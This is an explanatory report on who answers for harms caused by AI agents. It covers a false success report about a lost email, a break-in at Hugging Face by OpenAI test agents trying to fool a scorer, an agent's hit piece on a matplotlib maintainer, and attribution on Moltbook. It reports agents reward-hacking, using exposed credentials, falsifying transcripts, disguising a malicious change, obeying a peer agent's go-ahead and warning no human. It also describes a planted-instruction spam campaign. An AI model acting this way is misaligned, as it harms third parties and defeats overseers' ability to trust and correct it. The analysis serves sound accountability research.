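A fair division of liability depends on records of who did what. Cheong and colleagues propose documenting which party shaped the system at each stage, keeping logs that are traceable from training through to use, and recording each time a developer's rule overrides a user's instruction. A record of such overrides would have shown Quinn's operator that Moonshot, not a technical fault, had cut off the answers. Most current logs exist for debugging. Without better ones, a court may be unable to tell whether a harmful output came from careless testing, a risk the company knowingly took or a deliberate trade-off.

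For the lost email and the false assurance, the shares would turn on fairly specific facts, and different parties hold the evidence for them.

| Party | What would affect its share | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who asked | Whether Ash warned her that its operator would lose his email connection | Chat messages, tied to permanent user IDs | Discord and the people in the channel |
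| Operator | What access he gave Ash, and whether he knew of the security advice | Configuration files and their history | The operator |
| Model developer | How often this version of the model reports success without checking | Test results and training records | Moonshot |
| Framework maker | What the default settings and warnings were in February 2026 | Dated versions of the software and its documentation | Anyone, since the project is open source |

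An agent's own notes cannot replace these records, because the agent can change them. According to the project's memory dashboard, *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), three of the agents edited their text files 707 times in 22 days, including 71 edits to their main memory files. During the impersonation attack, the attacker had Ash rewrite its memory, and a version from that session names the agent "Amber". Anyone who relied on that file would have attributed Ash's actions to an agent that did not exist.

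Session transcripts are better evidence if someone other than the agent keeps them. Shapira describes how Doug and Mira sent in cleaned-up and redacted copies of their own logs for the study's website, with little involvement from their operator. That is harmless on a project page, but in a dispute the other side would want the originals. The email that contradicted Ash was on the servers of Proton, a company with no interest in the outcome.

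## Twelve hundred agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

The lost email at the university lab involved one agent and several people and firms. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents run by a single company, OpenAI, began working together without permission. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets.

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

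### From a request for help to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from that group.

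OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could reach a shared service for installing software. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave notes there and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

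The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would also check their transcripts for the intended method. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer and hoped that data on Hugging Face would show them how it worked. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them. The next day, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran commands on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories.

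OpenAI's version of the test never checked the transcripts. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

### No agent told a person

Hugging Face detected the break-in through its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was behind it (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems three days later. According to Willison's account of a conference talk by OpenAI, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. The two companies had to compare their records to identify the attacker, because no agent had told them.

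Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. They found three to six that considered it and none that did. One agent noted that it had no user to notify, and another decided that it was not its task to report exposed credentials. Some posted their concerns on the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority.

Yet agents were often candid with one another. Several apologised to the board for setting off false alarms, and one admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name. They could evidently recognise and report their own mistakes, but they reported them to other agents and were less honest with outsiders. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as temporary network diagnostics.

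OpenAI could give every agent in a test a way to contact a person. That might not be enough, because agents that noted that they had no way to report did not look for one.

### Holding each agent to its own act

Investigators could trace most events back to individual agents. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random, found the exact action that sent each of 93, and believe they identified the agent behind another six.

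Accountability is difficult here because each agent did only a small part of the break-in. The agent that started the message board asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. A second agent found some, and later found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server. A third reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others adopted it. OpenAI also describes an agent that confirmed a way to run commands on the servers but did not use it. Another agent later did.

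Suppose ten agents each carry out one step of a break-in. One could truthfully report "I posted a login that I found on a public page", and another "I tested whether a colleague's method works". All ten reports might be accurate without any of them describing a break-in. A reviewer would have to combine them to see it. The same was true when OpenAI's Astra loosened an instruction before passing it to a subagent, but that case involved two agents rather than hundreds.

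It is also hard to say that the break-in depended on any one agent. About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal research model, so if one had not found the credentials, another might well have.

One agent saw what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and decided against joining, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Another stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it. But refusals were rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

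These differences are useful to a developer that wants to know why some agents refused, but they do not give anyone a party to hold to account. The agents' runs are over, and OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model, so investigators can no longer question the agents.

### Blaming the coordinator

When people commit a crime together, courts often treat the organiser more severely than the followers. The obvious candidate for organiser here is an agent that joined the board on 9 July, took over the founder's notes and handed out hundreds of assignments. It sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, with its share falling from around 20% on the first day to around 5% by 11 July. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it.

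With a sample of 30, the true share could easily be anywhere from 15% to 50%. Even at the top of that range, half of the agents had no traceable link to the coordinator. An agent with a traceable link may have received an assignment unrelated to Hugging Face.

Most of the coordinator's assignments concerned ways to fool the scorer. Some related to the attack, but other agents led that work, and the coordinator seems to have lost interest when Hugging Face turned out to have no connection to the software it was trying to exploit. Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model found that only 25 had an assignment or division of labour among their reasons, while 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it. Most apparently joined because they had the same problem, not because another agent had told them to.

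A better argument for blaming the coordinator is that it helped set the agenda. The attack grew out of the collective effort to fool the scorer, and the coordinator did more than any other known agent to organise that effort, so its influence may have been larger than 10% suggests. But many agents were already working on the same projects when it arrived, and OpenAI's agents had been building improvised message boards since May. Removing the coordinator would probably have changed the attack without preventing it.

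### The company that ran them all

OpenAI trained the models, launched the agents and chose the safeguards. It took responsibility for the hack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent goes rogue in unprecedented hack*, but experts disagreed about how to describe its role. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools argues that describing an agent as acting on its own deflects criticism from the company, even though people decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, stresses how little direction the models needed.

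No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI created the conditions in which they did. They had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and the training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment. They turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. They also did not run the company's monitors of model reasoning on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

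The company had also received warnings.

| Date (2026) | Who noticed | What they found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | On-call responders | ExploitGym agents using a message board and probing the network | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
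| 5 July | Incident responders | Agents had taken administrator control of the shared software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Security staff, after an automatic alert | Unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Some OpenAI employees knew that agents were communicating, and others decided to restart the tests, so knowledge was scattered among the staff much as the attack was scattered among the agents. Holding the company responsible means that Hugging Face does not have to work out which employee knew what, but OpenAI still does. The company is now defining who must respond to such warnings, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

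Others also contributed to the break-in. Users left credentials exposed, the designers of ExploitGym included impossible tasks, and Hugging Face and the maker of the software service both had flaws in their systems that they did not know about. These facts might affect how a court would divide the damages. But none of these parties launched the agents, and only OpenAI could have stopped them all.

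Holding the company responsible is therefore the most convincing of the three approaches. Tracing individual acts is still necessary to show what the company has to answer for and what it should fix. Company-level responsibility works well here because OpenAI developed and operated every agent. If 1,200 customers had each run one, every customer could have correctly said that its own agent did very little.

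### Records that the agents could reach

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of these, or about 7%. As far as the investigators could tell, all the falsifications were small.

The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not a human investigator. Even so, the discovery weakens the case for trusting tool results over a model's reasoning, because that case holds only if the agent cannot interfere with the system that produces or records the results. Here the reasoning was sometimes more revealing than the tool results. The agents discussed falsification openly in it and showed no sign of trying to alter it, so an investigator who dismissed it as self-report would have missed one of the best clues.

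The 7% is a minimum, because the investigators' search missed some cases that they found in other ways, and more skilful falsification would be harder to detect. The investigators argue that if agents had gone much further, some intermediate cases should have turned up. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same search that missed some of the simple cases.

A few false entries could hardly overturn the conclusion that hundreds of agents took part. Hugging Face also had its own evidence of the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions that staff recovered from a sandbox the agents had used and compared with the company's logs. But a finding about what one agent did at one moment may rest on a single entry, so false entries most undermine attempts to judge each agent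 by its own acts.

Records can also be incomplete without anyone intending it. Some of the agents' virtual machines reset during the test, which wiped recent activity, and other transcripts seem to end early. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed. They think major changes to the board are unlikely, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check. A copy made on 13 July and stored out of the agents' reach would have removed most of this doubt.

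### Six days at OpenAI

According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), industry figures were asking for details three days after OpenAI disclosed its role, and the company promised a public report. OpenAI also invited the outside investigators on site for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, for a total of six days. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model.

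The later visits changed the findings. The investigators first worked with about 80 transcripts and then with about 285, which OpenAI's staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators traced a sample of messages and found that this set covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and provided a much fuller set for the third visit. The investigators did not learn until then that agents had succeeded in falsifying transcripts.

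OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreed questions did not cover the message boards in May, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, or the company's safeguards and response. The investigation is therefore a good source on what the agents did, but not on what OpenAI should have done. Most of the evidence about the warnings comes from OpenAI.

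The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes), so they gave most of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large part of the data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

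They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When it summarised the malicious change that an agent had passed off as network diagnostics, it did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive.

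This makes some findings less certain than others. The investigators found that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving humans, but a sympathetic reader could easily have missed examples, and could also have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. The finding that no agent warned a person is more certain, because a warning that got through would probably have left a trace at OpenAI or Hugging Face.

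OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, so they paraphrased other passages, and it withheld some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state that, except in places they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take this on trust, cannot check the paraphrases, and learn little about why the model behaved as it did.

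The investigators disclose that they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their main conclusions. It probably tilted the tone and emphasis in OpenAI's favour, so the findings that embarrass OpenAI deserve somewhat more confidence than the reassuring ones.

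### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts agree on the main events but differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents, they classified about 60% as mainly wanting this and roughly 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. They did not check the classification closely, and many agents wanted both. Still, the difference matters for prevention, because better protection of the answers would stop an agent that wants to copy them but would do little about one that already has an answer and wants to deceive whoever checks it.

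OpenAI's summary post gives several examples of agents that refused or objected, and concludes that some ethical limits remained active. Wijk and colleagues also found such cases, including one in which an agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. But they conclude that ethical concerns rarely restrained the agents, which fits better with a participation rate above 90%.

OpenAI writes in its summary post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but its technical report uses "could have". Only the first wording is an admission of failure. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator thezvi (2026) complains that OpenAI reflects too little on its decision-making and safety culture. The outside investigators could not fill that gap because their remit did not cover those subjects.

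The most serious disagreement is about the transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a separate, cleaner record. Neither account mentions one, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. If there is no such record, OpenAI's monitors may be reading false entries too. OpenAI could settle this by comparing the 96 transcripts with the logs its monitors received.

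## Agents of unknown ownership: the matplotlib article and Moltbook

Hugging Face eventually learned whose agents had broken in. A victim may never learn this on an open network, where agents of different operators meet and no common authority vets them. In February 2026, an agent on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, published an attack on a software developer named Scott Shambaugh. The agent was openly an AI, but nobody knew who ran it. Moltbook, the social network where Ash had posted its account of the lost email, was meant only for agents, yet people were behind many of the posts.

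### The rejected code

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing graphs in the Python programming language. It gets about 130 million downloads a month, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The post is the first of four about the case by Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library. Coding agents had been flooding the project with poor contributions, so the maintainers required any new code to involve a human who understands the change.

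On 10 February, a ten-day-old GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed replacing one function with a faster one in three files. Its benchmarks showed a 36% speedup. Matplotlib reserves this kind of task for newcomers, and Shambaugh had spent longer describing it than fixing it would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from it. He closed the request with a comment that Longterm Wiki reproduces: "Per your website you are an OpenClaw AI agent". OpenClaw is the framework that Ash ran on. Willison also noticed a row of crustacean emoji in the account's profile, a common sign of OpenClaw.

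The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". It then linked to the post from the discussion of its code. It later published an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

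The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It retracted the article, the reporter apologised, and readers left more than 1,300 comments under the site's statement. Shambaugh sees this as accountability working, since readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reputation to lose. Nobody could put the same pressure on whoever ran MJ Rathbun.

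The agent's own statements did not help in finding that person. In a comment preserved in the AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's third post, the agent wrote that it "was deployed by MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which is its own name and account. It also mentioned guidance it had received after the incident, apparently from the same "MJ". Shambaugh found the comment too confused to rely on.

### What the activity record showed

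GitHub publishes the time of each public action, so Shambaugh could reconstruct the agent's activity that week with a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him. MJ Rathbun worked for 59 hours straight, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. It published the attack eight hours into that stretch. It also wrote posts of around 1,000 words back to back, with research and invented facts, faster than a person could have written them by hand.

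This is good evidence that a machine did the work, but not that it acted without instructions. An operator could have sent it a one-line instruction to write about Shambaugh at any point in the 59 hours. That message would be on the operator's machine, not in GitHub's public record. Shambaugh also tried to infer something from the times of day when the agent was busiest, but it was often replying to other people, so the pattern mostly reflected when Americans were awake.

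He asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. To prove their claim, they were to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test shows that the claimant controls the account without revealing their identity.

### What the operator said

Six days after the attack, someone claiming to be the agent's operator posted a statement on its blog, much of which The Shamblog reproduced. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they ran the agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. If that is true, an investigator would need records from all of those companies to reconstruct the agent's activity.

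The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. They described their supervision as replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported a comment on its code. After the agent passed on complaints about the attack, the operator told it only to "act more professional". The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone.

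The public record establishes the code request, the attack, the apology and the 59 hours of activity. The statement appeared on the agent's blog, which shows that its author could publish there. Only the operator's word supports the claims about private instructions, supervision and the choice of models.

Some of the corroboration for the operator's statement is weaker than it looks. The agent had posted its own copy of SOUL.md on its blog, and it matched the operator's except that it lacked the last few lines. But the operator could also publish on that blog, so the two copies are not independent. The statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts use straight ones, which suggests that a person wrote the statement in a word processor. That person could still have lied about what they told the agent.

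Shambaugh personally estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a human wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. That order of likelihood seems right. The agent attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator enjoyed trolling, and there was little reason to expect the post to go viral. But the operator had an obvious motive to play down their role.

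The difference between the first two explanations matters less for accountability than it may seem. Even by their own account, the operator told the agent not to ask before replying to strangers and left it running for six days after it attacked one. A court might find negligence under the first explanation and intent under the second, but it would need an identifiable defendant under both.

The operator did face one mild consequence. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. The operator also wrote, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize," according to The Decoder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists the deployer as unknown. The operator chose which questions to answer and did not explain the six days. In Bovens's terms, they gave an account, but no forum could question them further.

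### People behind the agents on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins. The operator installs a text file with instructions for the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a timer that activates it at set intervals. Each time, the agent downloads the site's latest instructions, reads the feed and may write something. Registering takes one automated request, and a human then confirms the agent by email and with a post on X.

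Within days, agents on Moltbook seemed to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Then the security firm Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone. The database showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of roughly 88 each. It also exposed the agents' access keys, which anyone could use to post under any agent's name.

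Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting. The idea is that a heartbeat produces posts at even intervals, while a person prompts an agent whenever they feel like it. For each account, Li took the gaps between successive posts and calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

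An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of about 1.3. Li left out comments, because an agent may comment as soon as another one mentions it. The data covered 226,938 posts over two weeks, and 9,838 accounts met the five-post minimum.

| CoV | Accounts | Share | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous, very regular |
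| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous, regular |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Strongly suggests human prompting |

The last two rows add up to 54.8%, the paper's best-known figure. It is a share of accounts, not activity, and covers only accounts with enough posts to classify. The 5,387 accounts in those two rows are less than 10% of the 55,932 that Li observed, and they include agents that wrote their own posts after a human prompt. People have often overstated the figure. Shambaugh, for example, cites the study as showing that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots.

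### How far timing can be trusted

An agent can post irregularly without human prompting. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of early Moltbook agents, lists some ordinary reasons: another agent mentions it, the site limits its requests, its owner's laptop shuts down, or the owner runs out of credit with the model's provider. An agent can also wake up on schedule and decide not to post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of their study. Those accounts were plainly automated, with typical gaps between actions of under four minutes. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Their measure included comments, so the finding doesn't directly contradict Li's, but it shows that automated accounts can easily act at irregular intervals.

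Another problem is the 44-hour Moltbook outage that Li reports during the two weeks. The paper's description of the calculation mentions removing only gaps of under a second, so it may have counted the outage as a gap between posts. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap during the outage. With 30 normal gaps and that long one, its average gap is 5.3 hours, its standard deviation is 7.1 hours and its CoV is 1.3, so it would count as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Unless Li corrected for this, the 54.8% is too high, but the size of the error can't be known without recalculating it.

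Li relies on the same outage to validate the method, but the outage's dates are uncertain. The paper gives exact start and end times on 31 January and 3 February, which are about 68 hours apart. Elsewhere it gives a start date of 1 February, which would fit a 44-hour outage. But *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Moltbook data collected on 2 February, within the outage on either start date, and the data includes posts up to that day.

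The argument from the outage is also inconsistent. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-run agents returned first. But elsewhere Li attributes a high share of regular agents after the restart to heartbeat agents coming back before the humans did. The restart had cancelled every agent's login, so both kinds needed a person to reconnect them.

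No other evidence in the paper fills this gap. Promotional language and the type of owner account had no measurable relationship with timing. Li takes this to mean that they capture different aspects of human influence, but the same result would also be expected if timing were a poor indicator of human control. Li had no posts known to be prompted or unprompted to test the method on. Li acknowledges this and warns that errors may remain because the paper was written in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools.

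Li claims that none of six viral themes, such as consciousness and Crustafarianism, began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li could classify the timing of only four of the originators, three as irregular and one as unclear. But only 15.3% of all classifiable accounts were regular, so four accounts picked at random would include no regular one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The evidence about the phrase "my human", which seemed to show agents bonding with their owners, is better. The phrase appeared in 17.2% of posts before the outage, and Moltbook's instruction file had suggested that agents share something they had "helped your human with".

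Regular timing doesn't rule out a human either. An operator can schedule prompts, as Li notes, or write the opinions into SOUL.md and let the heartbeat publish them. Timing, including MJ Rathbun's 59 hours, is therefore fairly good evidence of automation but poor evidence of who decided what to say.

Sudden bursts of posts are easier to interpret. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) identified two spam campaigns on 31 January, in which the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 7,179 posts, about 3% of the posts in the study. In one minute, Hackerclaw's script published 4,999 copies of a message that ended "No more humans". The second campaign hid fake system instructions in a friendly greeting to make any agent that read it upvote and follow the accounts. The researchers think one person probably ran both campaigns. Moltbook had no test to keep scripts out at the time. It added one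 in early February, but people can get past it by hand or with a language model.

Li found a similar pattern in the comments. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments collected in the first period, nearly all of them on 5 February. When these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. Their comments were more varied than usual, which is slight evidence against this, though a script can vary its text. In both cases, timing linked the accounts to one another but did not identify who controlled them.

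### Credentials and who vouches for them

The simplest credential is a description that an agent publishes about itself. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in 2025, lets agents from different makers find one another and exchange tasks. Each agent has an "agent card", a small file that gives its name, provider, capabilities and connection details. The provider writes the card, so it is vouching for itself. Newer versions allow cards to be digitally signed, but a signature doesn't show whether the card is true. MJ Rathbun's website did much the same job as an agent card. It correctly identified Rathbun as an OpenClaw agent but didn't name the owner. The operator could have left the owner off an agent card too, by entering "MJ Rathbun" as the provider.

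Signed web requests are harder to fake. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare and others are developing, an agent's software signs each request to a website with a secret key. The website checks the signature against a public key that the key's owner publishes on an internet domain. The owner is vouching that the request came from its software. This works well for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which signs its requests, because a website that has trouble with the agent knows to complain to OpenAI. But the signature doesn't identify the customer who gave the agent its task.

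For someone running OpenClaw on their own machine, the key would lead to a domain they had registered, and registrars commonly keep owners' names private. A signature, much like the test Shambaugh proposed, could have shown that the same party ran MJ Rathbun and wrote the statement, but it would not have given him the operator's name.

A registry links an agent directly to its operator, but Moltbook shows that a weak registry may not reveal who that operator is. By 2 February, 20,894 agents had posted there, and Luo and colleagues found a linked X account for 17,745 of them (85%). To claim an agent, its owner had to post a set message on X, so Moltbook could confirm that somebody controlled that account. But of the 18,651 owner accounts Li examined, 30.9% had no followers and another 6.7% had handles that looked machine-made. An account with no followers may simply belong to a new user, but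 it offers little help to anyone looking for its owner. MJ Rathbun's operator said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook. If it registered there, the site would have had an email address and an X account for the operator, who could have created both just to register the agent.

A registry that checked passports or company records would have identified the operator, provided that GitHub turned away unregistered agents. GitHub was well placed to do so because the agent's code, comments and blog all went through it. Its terms already make a human responsible for any automated account and require a valid email address, but an email address doesn't establish legal identity. Even a strict registry would show only that a particular person had accepted responsibility for the agent, not whether that person had ordered the attack. An operator could also evade the registry by passing the agent off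 as human or paying someone else to register it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its early work on identity focuses mainly on how organisations can recognise agents and control their access using login standards that many businesses already use. In this setup, each company vouches for its own agents. The initiative was meant to develop standards and not to register anyone, so it would not have identified MJ Rathbun's operator. It could still help indirectly, because GitHub could more easily require a credential if all agents used the same format.

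### What agents disclose now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information about 30 prominent agents and asked their developers for corrections. Most did not, by default, tell users or third parties that they were AI. Some browsing agents were built to get past websites' anti-bot checks. ChatGPT's agent was the only one that signed its requests. Disclosure is probably less common across the open web, because the index covers well-known commercial products and a person running an open-source agent at home has fewer reasons to disclose anything.

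Someone who suspects they are talking to an AI can ask, but the answer depends heavily on the model and its instructions. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025), Diep told sixteen open-weight models to act as professionals, such as a neurosurgeon or a financial adviser, and then asked how they had acquired their expertise. Across 19,200 trials, the share of answers disclosing that the speaker was an AI ranged from 2.8% to 73.6%, depending on the model. Model size did not predict disclosure, which occurred in 61.4% of answers from a model with 14 billion parameters but only 4.1% of those from one with 70 billion.

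Disclosure also varied with the assigned profession. Models playing a financial adviser disclosed in roughly a third of their first answers, compared with under 4% for the neurosurgeon. Diep also tested adding a line to the instructions that explicitly allowed the models to say they were AI, and average disclosure rose from 23.7% to 65.8%. The models could evidently give the honest answer but often stayed in their assigned role. Whoever writes the role therefore has a large influence on what the models tell a stranger. The questions were about expertise, so the results don't show how often the models would deny being an AI if someone asked outright.

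### Whether voluntary labels backfire

One objection to voluntary labels is that honest operators will adopt them and dishonest ones won't, which makes every unlabelled account look human. Suppose, to test this, that a site has 1,000 accounts, of which 200 (20%) are agents and 20 (2%) are hostile agents. If 150 of the harmless agents label themselves, the share of agents among the 850 unlabelled accounts falls to 5.9% (50 accounts), but the share of hostile agents rises to 2.4% (20 accounts).

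People who assume unlabelled accounts are human will be right more often than before. But they will also be more likely to meet a hostile agent among those accounts, and less likely to expect one. So the objection is right about the risk, though the increase is small in this example. The harm would come mainly from readers who treat a missing label as proof that an account is human, and a site could discourage that by saying it hasn't checked unlabelled accounts.

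The matplotlib case doesn't fit the objection neatly, because MJ Rathbun was both labelled and hostile. It also shows that a label can be useful even when it doesn't identify whom to hold responsible. Because of the label, matplotlib could apply its rule, and Shambaugh knew that the angry article didn't come from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him.

A more serious problem is that MJ Rathbun's contribution was rejected because the agent was labeled as an AI. Shambaugh cited the agent's website when he closed the request. An operator who wants to get code accepted could reasonably conclude that the next agent should pose as a student. On Moltbook, people had a reason to pass off their own writing as an AI's, since a manifesto against humanity attracts far more attention if an AI seems to have written it.

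Laws that require disclosure penalize leaving the label off, but no one can impose the penalty without first finding the operator. Sites could instead require proof before an account can take certain actions. GitHub, for example, could let anyone read code but require a registered operator or proof of being human before an account proposes a change. An unlabelled account would then gain nothing from looking human. The disadvantage is that anonymous human contributors would also have to prove they are human, and some have good reasons not to want to.

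### The privacy cost of registration

Public registration can expose more than an operator's name. Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' posts on X and found that the agents tended to resemble their owners in topics, mood and style. They found that 34.6% of the agents had revealed sensitive information about their owners, such as jobs, health and money problems, that was not in the agents' public profiles. An AI model identified these disclosures, so the exact share is uncertain. Agents that resembled their owners more closely revealed such information slightly more often. Because Moltbook publicly linked each agent to an X account, any reader could connect the leaked details to the owner.

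A central register would also be a target for thieves, and Moltbook's own database was exposed within days of the site's launch. Naming operators publicly can also lead to harassment. Shambaugh had found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's operator, but he kept them to himself because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive. He still wants agents to be traceable to their owners, under rules that platforms must enforce.

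A sealed register could meet much of that demand while revealing less about operators. The public would see only an identification number, while the registrar would keep the operator's name and release it under a court order or a similar procedure. Shambaugh could have sent a complaint through the registrar on the first day, and a court could have obtained the name if he had sued. The registrar would have to be trustworthy, and a government could still abuse the procedure to unmask its critics.

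Limiting registration to agents that publish or contact strangers would reduce these risks. Someone whose agent only sorts their own email would not have to register it, but MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to register the agent before it proposed its first change to anyone's code.

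## A false police tip and the duty to report incidents

MJ Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously and chose which questions to answer. In October 2026, Anthropic went further and told the Philadelphia police that one of its agents, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent them an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder. The disclosure came from the company, not the agent, and the police could not have traced the message themselves. Anthropic had found it while reading through old records, and no reporting law seems to have required the company to look or to tell anyone.

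### An invented witness

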